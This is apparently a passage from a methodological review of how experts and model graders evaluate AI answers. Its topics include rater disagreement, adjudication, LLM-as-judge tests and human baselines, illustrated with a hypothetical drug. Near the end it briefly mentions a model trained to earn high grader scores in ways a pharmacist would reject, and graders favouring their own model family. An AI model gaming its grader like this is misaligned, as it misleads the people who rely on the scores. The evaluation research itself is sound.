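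The odds of a split were 28.0 ÷ 72.0 = 0.39 when context was missing and 13.2 ÷ 86.8 = 0.15 when nothing was uncertain, which gives the ratio of 2.55. For example, if a question about quellarin doesn't mention the patient's kidneys, one pharmacist may assume they are healthy while another marks the answer down for not asking. Adding a line about the patient would remove that disagreement. If the question is meant to test whether the model asks, the organiser can't add that line, so the criterion has to state how a good reply handles the missing information. These categories explain only 3.4% of the variation in disagreement, so better questions would prevent some splits but leave most of them.

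The ratio of 1.01 counts against the idea that disagreement among physicians indicates an open medical question, but less than it first appears to. Physicians can agree that a reply admits the evidence is unsettled and still disagree about which treatment they would choose. Yes/no criteria may not have let them record that disagreement.

### Why one panel agrees and another doesn't

Published agreement figures vary widely. Burn, Zwick and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Responsible and Privacy-Preserving Generation of Inpatient Clinical Discharge Notes*, reported poor agreement among physicians rating summaries of hospital stays. Magdziarz Ibrahim-El-Nur, Kaczmarek and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Specific Differences in Large Language Model Diagnostic Reasoning*, reported almost perfect agreement on diagnoses.

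| | Discharge notes | Diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | Nine physicians | Two physicians |
| Answers | 150 notes from five model set-ups | 360 answers from six models |
| Scale | Nine qualities, such as succinctness and usefulness, each rated 1 to 5 and added up | Up to 24 points, using a list of accepted diagnoses, evidence and tests |
| Spread in quality | Median totals from 28 to 33 out of 45 | Average of 19 for GPT-5 and 11 for Bielik, a Polish model |
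| Agreement | Krippendorff's alpha of 0.326 | Single-reviewer ICC of 0.972 |

Alpha and the ICC are different statistics, but that difference is too small to explain the gap. The two tasks differ more, since a physician can check whether "pulmonary embolism" is on the list of accepted diagnoses but has no such list for succinctness.

Adding up nine ratings also adds up differences in strictness. A physician who rates half a point lower than a colleague on every quality ends up 4.5 points lower in total, which is nearly the whole gap between the best and worst set-ups. Burn and colleagues' other results suggest that this matters. When they checked only which of two models' notes each physician preferred, pairs of physicians agreed 62% to 74% of the time, against 50% for random choices. (They also report a Kendall's W of 0.009, but nine people who ranked the notes at random would average about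 0.11, so that figure probably measures something else.)

The ICC depends just as much on how widely the answers vary in quality. Suppose reviewers' errors have a standard deviation of 2 points. If the answers' true scores have a standard deviation of 6 points, the ICC is 36 ÷ (36 + 4) = 0.90. If the true scores have a standard deviation of only 2 points, the ICC falls to 4 ÷ (4 + 4) = 0.50, even though the reviewers' errors are no larger. In *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026), 16 experts gave nearly all the answers top scores, and the average correlation between two experts was only 0.158.

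A low agreement figure therefore does not prove that the reviewers were poor, and the figure can be high even when reviewers often disagree slightly. The two physicians who scored diagnoses differed in their totals for 125 of the 360 answers, usually by a point or two, but these differences were small compared with the wide range in the answers' quality.

### What to do with a split verdict

Suppose five pharmacists rate two new answers about quellarin for safety on a scale of 1 to 5, where 3 is a pass. Answer C gets 4, 4, 4, 4 and 1. The pharmacist who gave it a 1 noticed that it doesn't warn people with kidney disease, who must not take the drug. Answer D gets 3, 3, 3, 4 and 4.

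| Method | Answer C | Answer D |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Pass, 4 to 1 | Pass, 5 to 0 |
| Average | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| Adjudication by a senior pharmacist | 1, after a check of the guideline | Not needed |
| Full distribution | Four 4s and a 1, with the reason | Three 3s and two 4s |

Majority voting and averaging both fail here because four of the five pharmacists missed the same thing. If the fifth had given a 1 out of dislike for short answers, the votes would have been the same but the majority would have been right. Telling the two cases apart requires the fifth pharmacist's written reason. Adjudication uses that reason but relies on one person's judgement. Keeping the full distribution of scores loses nothing, but somebody still has to decide whether patients may see Answer C.

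Adjudication suits disputes that a guideline or a calculation can settle. If pharmacists differ about how much detail a patient wants, a senior colleague's preference is only one more opinion, and it is more honest to report the distribution of views. Many datasets have too few labels per case to allow much choice of method. In 94.1% of the HealthBench cases, exactly two physicians gave a label, so any disagreement is a tie, and two labels are too few to show much about the distribution.

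Mathematicians have tried several of these methods on the same kind of work. In First Proof, a project that tests AI systems on unpublished research problems, referees write reports on each proof. In the second round, the organisers used at least two reports per proof to place it in one of four grades, from essentially flawless to rejected (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, *First Proof Second Batch*, 2026). The third round averaged correctness scores that ran from −1 to 1, and a proof passed with an average of 0.5 or more, according to *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026). *From Solvers to Research* (2026) adds that a wrong proof could score below zero while a blank page scored zero, which penalises a system for wasting its referees' time. Negative scores also give a doubtful referee more power, because a proof with scores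 of 1 and 0 passes but one with scores of 1 and −1 fails.

*Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) used proofs from the second round to test automatic checkers. It dropped one error-prone system and then every proof on which the referees disagreed, which left 16 proofs. This gives a cleaner answer key, but a checker that does well on those 16 may still fail on the disputed proofs.

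Organisers usually don't have the resources to adjudicate every answer. Magdziarz Ibrahim-El-Nur and colleagues sent only the 18 answers with the largest gaps to a third physician. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026) proposes using disagreement between models to find the cases that most need an expert. Both approaches save time, but they miss mistakes that all the raters or models make. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026), which covers automated judges in medicine, therefore recommends that auditors who don't know the verdict also review a random sample of cases on which verdicts agree. Human panels need the same precaution, because a panel of only the four pharmacists who missed the warning would have shown no disagreement.

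### Who counts as an expert

A licensed pharmacist may not know the particular drug an answer is about. MedArena only checks that its voters are clinicians, while GDPval also used interviews, background checks and a quiz. First Proof needed people who could follow proofs in narrow fields, so it asked the author of each problem to suggest referees and recruited three per problem, 30 in all. Asking for recommendations turns up specialists whom a credential check would miss, but it also favours people who know the author and may think alike.

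Seniority and specialty are weaker guides to whose verdict should count than they seem. The most experienced lawyers in JudgmentBench were the least likely to choose the drafts meant to be better. Borgohain and Mariathas found no sign that physicians disagreed less within their own specialty, but they had to guess each physician's specialty from their assigned cases, so they could easily have missed an effect.

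Reviewers also need to know how models fail. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), subject experts testing a system that answers scholarly questions overlooked invented citations. The study suggests that they didn't expect a model to make up sources and had little time to check. A short entrance test could cover both subject knowledge and knowledge of model failures by including, for example, one answer with a doubled dose and another with a reference that doesn't exist.

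Expert work is expensive even where pay is low, because it takes so many hours. Zheng and colleagues report that physicians needed 8 hours to write an easy case with its criteria and 16 to write a hard one, plus 2 to 4 hours for a colleague's review. The 2,500 cases took roughly 35,000 to 40,000 hours and cost around 1.6 million yuan, or about 40 to 46 yuan (some $6) an hour. The total cost is approximate, so the real rate may have been higher. The lawyers' time in JudgmentBench, worth about $1,600 a task, is a better guide to costs at a Western hospital or law firm.

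Some reviewers may save time by asking a chatbot. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) surveyed researchers who collect written work from crowdworkers. Of the 44 who had noticed workers using language models, most had expected it and about 70% had taken precautions, such as disabling copy and paste. Nine found out because workers told them. The survey doesn't cover experts, but a physician paid a fixed fee per answer has the same incentive to save time. If three pharmacists each consult the same chatbot, their agreement partly measures the chatbot's consistency. Paying by the hour weakens the incentive. Organisers can also bring reviewers into one room, as First Proof did for two days at Harvard, but few projects can afford to.

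### What lay reviewers miss

Lay reviewers cost less and are easier to find, so the case for experts depends on their noticing things that other people miss. *What Users Cannot See* (Chi, Ganesan and colleagues, 2026) tested this on emotional support. GPT-5.6 replied to Reddit posts from people who were venting or asking for advice, and two clinically trained raters and 94 American adults judged the replies. They judged whether the replies soothed the writer, offered another way of seeing the situation, or endorsed the writer's view of what had happened and who was to blame, which can sound kind while reinforcing a mistaken grievance.

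About three lay raters judged each reply. By majority vote, they noticed 18 of the 30 instances of endorsement that both experts had found (60%, with a 95% interval from 42% to 75%). They rarely saw endorsement where both experts saw none. They also rated replies written in the role of a friend about as helpful as those in the role of a therapist (2.87 and 2.78 out of 4), although the friend's replies contained more endorsement.

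The two experts agreed less about endorsement (kappa 0.40) than about soothing (0.80), so their verdicts on endorsement weren't a firm standard. The 30 instances include only those that both experts noticed. Single lay raters agreed very little about endorsement (ICC 0.08), but averaging their ratings helped. The lay average agreed with the experts' average (kappa 0.41) about as well as the experts agreed with each other, though averaging the two experts also raises that figure. The study didn't measure whether endorsement harms anyone, and sometimes the writer really has been treated unfairly.

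A crowd can also end up judging the wrong thing. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (2026) reanalysed summaries that both experts and crowdworkers had rated. Expert ratings distinguished between the systems that wrote the summaries, while crowd ratings varied mainly with the article being summarised. A language model's scores correlated at 0.55 with the experts' ratings and 0.04 with the crowd's, and a panel of three experts predicted the crowd's ratings no better than the model did. Freitag and colleagues' translation study had already found that amateur and professional ratings can rank systems differently.

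Lay verdicts are still useful, because patients are the best judges of whether they understand an answer about quellarin. A pharmacist may wrongly assume that patients understand it. But a patient who finds an answer clear and kind can't be expected to notice a missing warning about kidney disease.

### Answers that are better than the key

Experts make mistakes too, and strong models now expose them. For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished theoretical physics problems, with solutions, from specialists. The team first marked several answers by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra as wrong. The specialists then found subtle errors in their own solutions, and once they had corrected them, Astra's answer was right in every one of these cases. Its final score was 49 out of 50. Two questions also hadn't fully specified their conventions, so the team widened the answer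 key to accept the different conventions the models had chosen.

The better a model is, the larger the share of its apparent mistakes that come from errors in the answer key. Suppose the key is wrong on 4 of 100 questions. A model that is right on 98 will lose about 6 marks, 2 through its own errors and 4 through the key's, so two-thirds of those losses are unfair. A model that is right on 60 will lose about 42 marks, of which only 2 or 3 are unfair. An organiser who never rechecks the key will underrate the best model most and make the gap between strong models hard to see.

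Grading should therefore normally include a way to appeal. In *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026), a model checked AI-written proofs and flagged 29 as wrong. Two mathematically trained experts reviewed all 29 and cleared three. The model had flagged those three for omitting a case that a longer human proof included but the statement to be proved didn't require.

If appeals start only when a model loses a mark, they can only raise its score. When a physicist and a model make the same mistake, their answers match and nobody rechecks them. This is a real possibility in TheoPhysEval, because some of the specialists used AI tools to work out their solutions. A fairer procedure also checks a random sample of accepted answers, ideally by having a second specialist compare the key with the model's answer without knowing which is which. After any correction, the organiser should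 rescore every model and publish the new version of the key.

### Critiques as an aid to the reviewer

Most professional questions have no answer key for experts to correct. A model can instead write a critique listing possible faults in an answer for the expert to check. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), an early test of this approach, found that OpenAI's CriticGPT caught many more errors planted in code than human contractors did. The contractors typically spent 50 minutes on a task but sometimes lacked the specialist knowledge it needed, so the test is weak evidence of how critiques would help the best reviewers.

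In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) tested critiques with 12 people who had teaching experience. The participants rated 12 teaching videos on ten qualities, then saw a model's scores and reasons and could revise their own. Their average distance from a reference score fell from 0.87 to 0.73 on a five-point scale, and alpha rose from 0.38 to 0.50. The improvement is less certain than it looks because the researcher who set the reference scores had read the model's comments. Also, no group rated the videos a second time without seeing those comments, so some of the gain may come from rating the videos twice.

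Dong and colleagues also changed some of the model's scores by at least two points to test whether the reviewers would notice. The reviewers' ratings of how far they agreed with the model distinguished a planted error from a sound score 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The reviewers could detect errors, but not reliably, even though their instructions warned that the assistant could be wrong.

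A wrong critique can make human ratings worse. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), raters who saw a model's verdict, evidence and reasoning did worse than unaided raters on the examples the model got wrong. A shared critique can also narrow the range of opinion. In *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four people rated a research paper with the help of the same AI-written critique and gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6. The paper's original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. With only one paper rated, we can't tell whether the critique corrected the extreme ratings or just pulled everyone towards the middle.

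Recording one's own verdict first, as the annotators in *WhoSaidIt* did, offers some protection against being swayed by other judgments. In *DECODE* (2026), a small study in which experts labelled what parts of a language model respond to, one expert read a summary of other interpretations before looking at the examples and later had to change three labels. Two others formed their own view first and didn't show this bias. The software in *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) enforces this order by hiding the automatic criteria until reviewers have written their own and graded the answer.

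After reading the critique, a pharmacist could change the first verdict or explain why the objection is wrong. If the platform keeps the first and final verdicts, an auditor can count how often a critique led to a justified correction and how often it led a pharmacist to abandon a correct verdict.

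## Whether a model can grade in the experts' place

A pharmacist who checks a model's critique still has to read every answer. The main argument for letting a model grade alone is that it saves far more time and money. In *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, a RAND report, Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026) found that a model grader took over a thousand times less time and money than people without expert training, and experts cost even more. But because experts often disagree with each other, a model can agree with them as often as a typical expert does without being especially accurate.

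The main argument against replacing experts is that the grading model may have the same gaps in knowledge as the model it grades. If both learned from the same outdated web page that adults take 500 mg of quellarin, twice the correct dose, the grader will pass an answer that recommends it. The grader may also favour answers from its own developer's models. Experts miss errors too, but if no expert reads the answers, nobody can notice the errors the grader misses.

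### Tuning a grader on experts' verdicts

The usual compromise is for experts to label a sample and a model to grade the rest. Suppose pharmacists label 300 answers as safe or unsafe. The organiser uses 200 of them to adjust the grader's instructions, rewording a criterion or adding an example where its labels differ from theirs. The organiser then tests the grader once on the other 100. If its labels match the pharmacists' closely enough, it grades the thousands of answers they didn't label. If they don't match and the organiser changes the instructions again, the next test needs newly labelled answers, because the first 100 have now been used for tuning.

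Keeping some labels back matters because people easily fit instructions to the examples in front of them. *EvalAssist* (Desmond, Ashktorab and colleagues, 2025) describes IBM software in which users write a criterion, try it on a few answers and then apply it to a large batch. The software has had more than 700 users, and those who worked with one question and a small set of answers tended to write criteria that fitted those examples too closely. No single grader did best on every task, so an organiser should try several.

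More elaborate tuning doesn't necessarily bring a model's grades closer to those of experts. Dev and colleagues compared five ways of giving a rubric to a model grader, using essays, two kinds of biology task and attempts to make models misbehave, all already graded by experts. The simplest put the whole rubric into one prompt. The others had a model rewrite the rubric first, turned it into a list of items, split it into smaller criteria, or used software to optimise the prompt. The single prompt did best, cutting the average distance from the experts' scores by 9 to 25 percentage points compared with baseline graders. Rewriting and optimising often added noise or fitted the grader to the artificial examples used for tuning.

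Breaking the rubric into smaller criteria consistently left the model's scores further from the experts' scores than simpler methods did, although Google's human reviewers agreed with each other more when they answered narrow questions. These are different measures, but a platform shouldn't assume that a format that suits pharmacists also suits a model.

In a small pilot, the best model grader matched or beat people without expert training, which supports RAND's recommendation to use graders in place of such people. The pilot provides little evidence on whether graders can replace experts, and Dev and colleagues advise developers to check their graders against experts before relying on them.

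### GDPval's automated grader

OpenAI built a model grader from GPT-5 to compare GDPval's office work the way professionals do. It agreed with a professional 65.7% of the time, while two professionals agreed with each other 70.8% of the time. Picking at random would give 50% to 56% agreement, so the grader achieved only about two-thirds to three-quarters of the professionals' agreement beyond chance.

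The 65.7% also leaves out work that the grader couldn't handle. Patwardhan and colleagues excluded 12 of the 220 tasks and any attempts where the grader crashed or returned no valid score. The grader has no internet access, so it can't judge a task that involves finding music online. It can run only Python, which ruled out three software tasks, and it struggles with sounds other than speech. It also lacks some fonts, so a document may look different to the grader than it did to the professional who made it.

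The grader agreed less with professionals about work by strong OpenAI models. Patwardhan and colleagues connect this to earlier evidence that models often favour their own answers. A grader that was too harsh on OpenAI's models would also disagree with the professionals, so low agreement doesn't prove favouritism. The professionals also agreed less with one another about strong work, but the grader came closest to their level of agreement on other companies' models, so judging its own family probably makes it less reliable. Patwardhan and colleagues still recommend expert comparison and don't consider the grader a full substitute.

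### A grader that matched HealthBench's physicians

The best result for a model grader in medicine comes from *MeditronFO*, the project on clinical models. It tested Google's open model Gemma-4-31B on the 29,511 HealthBench cases in which physicians had labelled a criterion as met or not met. The model's macro F1 was 0.698 (95% interval 0.692 to 0.705), compared with 0.672 for the physicians.

F1 measures how well a grader finds one kind of case:

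F1 = 2 × hits ÷ (2 × hits + false alarms + misses)

Macro F1 is the average of the F1 for "met" and the F1 for "not met", so a grader can't score well by always giving the more common verdict. About 77% of the physicians' labels were "met", so a grader that always answered "met" would agree with them about 77% of the time. Its F1 would be 0.87 for "met" but 0 for "not met", which gives a macro F1 of only 0.44.

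The test compared each physician with the others who had labelled the same case, usually just one, so the result means that the grader matched a physician's label slightly better than a second physician did. That is good evidence for using the grader instead of paying one physician to apply these criteria.

However, the test covered only HealthBench's 34 general criteria. Most of the benchmark's criteria are each specific to one conversation, and the test had no physicians' labels for those. The choice of grader makes a large difference on those criteria, as scores for OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b show.

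| Grader | All conversations | Hard conversations | General criteria only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI's published scores) | 53.0 | 22.8 | 90.6 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 59.9 | 34.4 | 84.2 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 69.3 | 50.2 | 90.1 |

The last two graders scored exactly the same answers, but their scores differ by 9.4 points on all conversations and 15.8 on the hard ones. OpenAI's scores come from a separate run of the same model at the same low reasoning setting. When OpenAI ran the model at the highest reasoning setting, its score rose by 4.6 points, less than the 6.9 points gained by changing the grader from GPT-4.1 to Gemma. No single correction would remove the gap between graders, because it changes direction on the general criteria. *MeditronFO* therefore compares models only under the same grader and doesn't compare its scores with published ones.

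Using one grader throughout doesn't remove the problem when that grader favours some models over others. *MeditronFO* also had graders choose between pairs of answers to difficult clinical cases. A medical version of the open model Apertus had a win rate of 41.4% against Google's MedGemma when Gemma-4-31B judged, and 28.9% when Qwen3.8-27B did (ties count as half a win). Bias towards a grader's own model family can't explain this gap, because MedGemma is in Gemma's family and Apertus did better when Gemma judged.

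The project showed each of its three graders every pair in both orders and counted a verdict that changed with the order as a tie. The main results came from the graders' majority vote, but the project also published each grader's results separately. Apertus lost to MedGemma under all three graders, so that conclusion is more reliable than any of the percentages.

### The Alternative Annotator Test

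Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a rule for deciding when a grader is good enough to replace an expert, which none of the results above provides. The test requires at least three experts and the model to label the same 50 to 100 answers.

The analyst first leaves out one expert. For each answer, the analyst counts how many of the remaining experts agree with the model's verdict and how many agree with the left-out expert's. The model or the left-out expert earns a point for having the higher count, and both earn a point if they tie. The analyst then divides each one's points by the number of answers to get a share between 0 and 1.

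The analyst then makes an allowance for cost. A model is much cheaper than an expert, so it may be worth using even if it is slightly worse. The model beats the expert if

model's share > expert's share − allowance

and a t-test shows that chance is an unlikely explanation. Calderon and colleagues suggest an allowance of 0.2 when the reviewers are experts and 0.1 when they are crowdworkers. The analyst repeats all this for every expert, corrects for having run several tests, and counts the experts that the model beat. If it beat at least half, it passes.

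Suppose three pharmacists and a model judge 100 answers about quellarin as safe or unsafe. All four agree on 44 answers. On each of the other 56, one differs from the other three: pharmacist A on 16 answers, B on 18, C on 2 and the model on 20.

The first comparison leaves out A and checks how well A and the model each match B and C. On the 16 answers where A differs from all the others, the model matches B and C, so only the model earns a point. On the 20 answers where the model differs from all the others, only A earns a point. They tie on the other 64, which earns each of them a point. The model's share is (64 + 16) ÷ 100 = 0.80, and A's is (64 + 20) ÷ 100 = 0.84.

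| Pharmacist left out | Model's share | Pharmacist's share | After the allowance of 0.2 | p-value | Model beats the pharmacist? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.64 | 0.005 | Yes |
| B | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.62 | 0.002 | Yes |
| C | 0.80 | 0.98 | 0.78 | 0.32 | No |

The p-value is the probability of a result at least this favourable to the model if it were no better than the pharmacist after the allowance. The first two results remain significant after correcting for multiple tests, so the model beats two of the three pharmacists and passes.

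The model passes even though all three pharmacists contradict it on a fifth of the answers. Without the allowance it would not have beaten any of them, and with an allowance of 0.1 it would still have failed. An allowance based on cost is largest for experts because they are the most expensive reviewers, but in medicine, mistakes in experts' work are often also the most harmful. A hospital could set a smaller allowance or require the model to beat every expert. Calderon and colleagues mention stricter thresholds for high-stakes work.

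The test also rewards conformity. Calderon and colleagues prove that a grader that always gave the majority's verdict would get the highest possible share. In the earlier example, four of five pharmacists missed that an answer lacked a warning about kidney disease. A model that also missed this would earn a point against the one pharmacist who noticed.

When Calderon and colleagues tried the test on ten datasets with models from 2024, the results depended heavily on the task. At first, no model passed on either of two expert-labelled datasets, one of chatbot conversations and one of summaries. Given four worked examples, two models passed on the summaries. On photographs of skin lesions, the models passed on colour but did less well on asymmetry and irregular borders. A model that passes overall can therefore be unfit to grade one criterion, so a platform should test each criterion separately.

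Requiring the same experts to label every answer rules out many real projects. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by several of the same researchers, drops this requirement. The test draws three human labels for each answer, replaces one with the model's, and measures how much Krippendorff's alpha changes, repeating this on many random samples of the answers. The model passes if disagreement, measured as 1 − alpha, rises by less than 10% in at least 95% of the samples. For example, if the human reviewers' alpha is 0.60, their disagreement is 0.40. With the model's labels included, disagreement must stay below 0.44, which means alpha must stay above 0.56.

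Omar and colleagues tested 18 newer models on 20 datasets. The models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset, or 95 when each used its best prompt. The right answers were known for one dataset, of small photographs. Nine combinations of model and prompt were at least as accurate as the average person on it, and eight of them passed. None of the 36 less accurate combinations passed. This is reassuring, but recognising what is in a photograph is very different from judging a dose. Omar and colleagues advise against using the test when the human reviewers' alpha is below 0.2, because in simulations a model that answered at random could pass when alpha was below 0.1.

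### Equal agreement, unequal accuracy

Both tests measure agreement with people, but two graders can agree with an expert equally often and still differ greatly in accuracy. Suppose a pharmacist judges whether 100 answers are safe and is wrong about 10 of them.

| | Grader X | Grader Y |
|---|---|---|
| Answers the pharmacist got right (90) | Agrees on all 90 | Agrees on 80, wrong on 10 |
| Answers the pharmacist got wrong (10) | Disagrees on all 10, so right | Agrees on all 10, so wrong |
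| Agreement with the pharmacist | 90% | 90% |
| Accuracy | 100% | 80% |

A model grader and a pharmacist may make the same mistakes, for example by relying on the same old guideline, so higher agreement between them doesn't necessarily mean the grader is more accurate. It usually would if their mistakes were independent. Omar and colleagues acknowledge that bias shared by people and models limits every test that relies on human labels.

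Two graders with the same accuracy may misjudge different answers. One might be too strict about the layout of ten harmless answers, while the other passes ten answers with doubled doses. The evidence suggests that model graders are weak at catching errors of the second kind. When model graders applied the benchmarks' own rubrics, they missed most of the wrong doses that Farrow and colleagues had planted. In a check of *MeditronFO*'s training data, two model graders found three of six factual errors and one of four hallucinations, though ten errors are too few for a reliable rate.

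*MeditronFO*'s comparisons of clinical answers show how an overall figure can hide this. Gemma-4-31B matched the clinicians' verdict on 76.4% of the 576 pairs where they all preferred the same answer or all called a tie. These are probably the easier pairs, since the clinicians agreed about them. On safety alone, the model's kappa with individual clinicians was 0.204, compared with 0.306 between clinicians. The clinicians agreed too little for these labels to establish whether they or the model judged safety better. Checking a sample of doses against a guideline would provide more evidence.

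### Referee reports judged by a model and by editors

In a recent study of academic peer review, *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, King and Worthington (2026) had both a model grader and experts judge the same kind of work. They took 134 referee reports on 124 draft papers from rapidPeer, a Harvard service that pays outside scholars well for detailed comments. Of the 74 authors who answered a survey, 88% had rated the report they received as high or very high quality. Claude Opus 4.8 then wrote two competing reports on each paper, one with the same instructions as the scholars and one with a special prompt and web search.

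King and Worthington chose OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as the grader so that it wouldn't be judging writing from its own model family. It was given each pair of reports in both orders, and a report won only if it was preferred both times (Dolan, 2026, *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons*). Three former journal editors separately judged a random sample without knowing that a model had written one report in each pair.

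| | GPT-5.5 | Three former editors |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs judged | 134 | 10 |
| Verdicts for the AI report | All 134 pairs; at least 132 when it could also read the paper | 26 of 30 |

*AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews* (Turner, 2026) gives the figures for the editors and for the grader's clean sweep. The check with the full paper comes from Dolan.

The editors' verdicts are the stronger evidence that the AI reports were better, but there are only 30 of them. If the verdicts were independent, the 95% interval for how often editors prefer the AI reports would run from about 70% to 95%. The true uncertainty is larger because three editors each judged the same ten pairs.

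The grader chose the AI report every time. This matched the editors' choice in 87% of cases, but a program that always chose the AI report without reading either one would have matched them just as often. The grader's kappa with the editors is 0 because its choice never varied. It disagreed with the editors the four times they preferred the human report. It may have been right in every case, but we can't tell from the study whether it would recognise a better human report.

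King and Worthington tested other explanations for the AI reports' lead. The lead held against human reports of similar length and against human reports rewritten in the AI's style. The AI reports also contained about a third as many incorrect claims about the papers. These checks make it less likely that style alone explains the result. The study didn't measure whether the reports led authors to write better papers, and it doesn't address which papers a journal should publish.

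### How much experts still have to check

About 100 labelled answers are often enough to test overall agreement, according to Omar and colleagues, but testing whether a grader catches rare dangers takes many more. To be 95% confident that a grader misses fewer than 5% of dangerous answers, pharmacists would have to see it catch 59 in a row, because a grader that missed 5% would catch all 59 less than 5% of the time (0.95⁵⁹ = 0.048). If one answer in 50 is dangerous, they would have to read nearly 3,000 ordinary answers to find 59. Planting errors in sound answers takes much less work, though planted errors may be easier or harder to spot than real ones.

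Experts' labels can also correct the grader's results. Suppose a grader passes 92% of 10,000 answers as safe, and pharmacists then check a random 200. They find that it wrongly passed 10 answers and wrongly failed 2, so it overstated the share of safe answers by 8 ÷ 200, or 4 percentage points. The corrected estimate is 88%, with a margin of error of about 3.4 points, compared with about 4.5 points from the pharmacists' 200 verdicts alone. Adding the grader's 10,000 nearly free verdicts makes the estimate about as precise as one from 350 expert verdicts. This saves about 150 expert verdicts, and a more accurate grader would save more.

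This correction applies only to the answers from which the pharmacists drew their sample. A grader needs a new test when its developer updates it, when anyone edits its prompt or rubric, and when the specialty or guideline changes. It also needs one when the form of judgement changes, because the model graders in JudgmentBench did much better at comparing drafts than at scoring them.

A grader should be tested again when the models it grades improve. This is the easiest reason to overlook, because the grader itself hasn't changed. GDPval's grader agreed most with professionals about weak work, so a test on last year's answers will probably overstate how well it grades newer ones. The problem is harder when a developer trains a model to score well with a particular grader, because the model may learn to earn high scores in ways that a pharmacist would reject. Pharmacists should then label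 a fresh sample of answers from each new version, starting with those whose scores rose most.

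## What expert verdicts show about a model

Each expert judges only particular answers, so a developer who announces that its model matches professionals has inferred this from the average of their verdicts. The average supports the claim only if the questions resemble the profession's work, the human answers used for comparison are typical of its members, and there are enough separate questions to rule out luck.

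### Which work the questions represent

Patwardhan and colleagues chose GDPval's 44 occupations by taking the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP and, within each, the mostly digital occupations with the highest total pay. They counted an occupation as digital if at least 60% of its tasks were digital, after weighting the tasks by factors such as importance and frequency. They left out physical work and tasks that need personal data, proprietary software, a lot of unwritten knowledge or conversation with other people. A model's good result on lawyers' tasks therefore covers drafting a document, but not meeting the client to learn what it is for.

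The requests also spell out the context. GPT-5 did worse when the team cut them to 42% of their length, leaving out details such as where to find a figure in the reference files. People at work often start from requests like the shortened ones.

Every occupation has the same weight in the headline figure because each contributes five tasks. The strongest models nearly matched professionals in government, retail and wholesale work, but every model did badly in some other sectors. The result for accountants is therefore more useful to an accounting firm than the headline figure, although five tasks provide only weak evidence.

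### Which professionals the model is compared with

The people who did the human work in GDPval had 14 years' experience on average and typically spent about seven hours on a task. *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes* (Mwaniki, Musau and colleagues, 2026) used a very different human baseline. Kenyan nurses described cases from their own practice, and the researchers sampled 507 of these descriptions. Fifty-one medical graduates, 27 of whom had less than a year's experience, answered them in teams at a workshop. They wrote by hand and usually spent 10 to 15 minutes on each case.

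Five models answered the same cases in mid-2025. Six family physicians scored the answers from 1 to 5 on 11 dimensions, without seeing which model had written each one. A higher score is always better, so a 5 for harm means very little harm.

| Dimension | Clinicians' average | Models' averages |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves out nothing critical | 2.58 | 4.16–4.68 |
| Follows medical guidelines | 2.86 | 4.25–4.72 |
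| Severity of possible harm | 3.16 | 4.29–4.68 |
| Likelihood of harm | 3.68 | 4.54–4.81 |
| Avoids irrelevant content | 4.28 | 4.25–4.35 |
| Avoids demographic bias | 4.86 | 4.91–4.94 |

The models did better than the clinicians on nine of the 11 dimensions. The table shows four of those nine, and the other five include clarity and logical structure. The two groups were about level on irrelevant content and demographic bias.

 

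The scores for demographic bias show a ceiling effect, in which nearly everyone scores close to the maximum, so the scale can't separate them. The clinicians averaged 4.86 out of 5, so even a model with a perfect score would have led them by only 0.14. The five models' scores were also bunched near the top on most dimensions, so the study gives little basis for ranking them. A ceiling tends to hide differences, so it can't explain the models' large leads over the clinicians on other dimensions.

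Length might explain part of the differences between the clinicians' results and the models'. The clinicians' answers had a median of 100 words, and the models' medians ranged from 377 to 1,015. A longer answer has more room for warnings and alternative diagnoses, which helps most with omissions, where the clinicians did worst. It may also help with harm, since leaving out an urgent referral can be dangerous. The physicians didn't find more irrelevant content in the long answers. But models whose answers differed greatly in length got similar scores, so any benefit from length must level off, perhaps well before 1,000 words.

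Format is harder to rule out as a cause of the lead. Mwaniki and colleagues acknowledge that length and structure may have revealed which answers came from models. Pairs of physicians agreed only weakly, with weighted kappas from −0.10 to 0.55. Random disagreement largely averages out over 507 cases, so it couldn't produce a lead of 1.5 points, but a shared preference for orderly, thorough answers could contribute to it.

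The two sides also had different instructions. The clinicians were to advise a nurse, whose basic competence they could assume. The researchers prompted each model to act as a professor of primary healthcare and use local guidelines. But they had also removed 231 poor or incomplete clinician answers before drawing the sample, which favored the clinicians. The results are good evidence that these models write fuller and safer advice than mostly junior doctors do in short notes. To test whether the models have more medical knowledge, researchers could give both sides the same instructions and a 150-word limit.

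### Ties and the meaning of 50%

GPT-5.2 Thinking won or tied 70.9% of its GDPval comparisons with professionals, and the Pro version 74.1%, according to Towards AI's *TAI #183*, a newsletter. It calls 50% the key threshold, but when ties count as successes, 50% is below parity. Suppose two equally good pharmacists tie in 20% of comparisons and split the rest. Each wins 40% and therefore wins or ties 60%. In general,

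wins plus ties at parity = 50% + half the share of ties

GPT-5.2 Thinking lost 29.1% of its comparisons, so it passes this stricter test unless more than 41.8% were ties. Claude Opus 4.1, the best model in the original GDPval study, failed the test because it won or tied 47.6% of its comparisons and therefore lost more often than it won.

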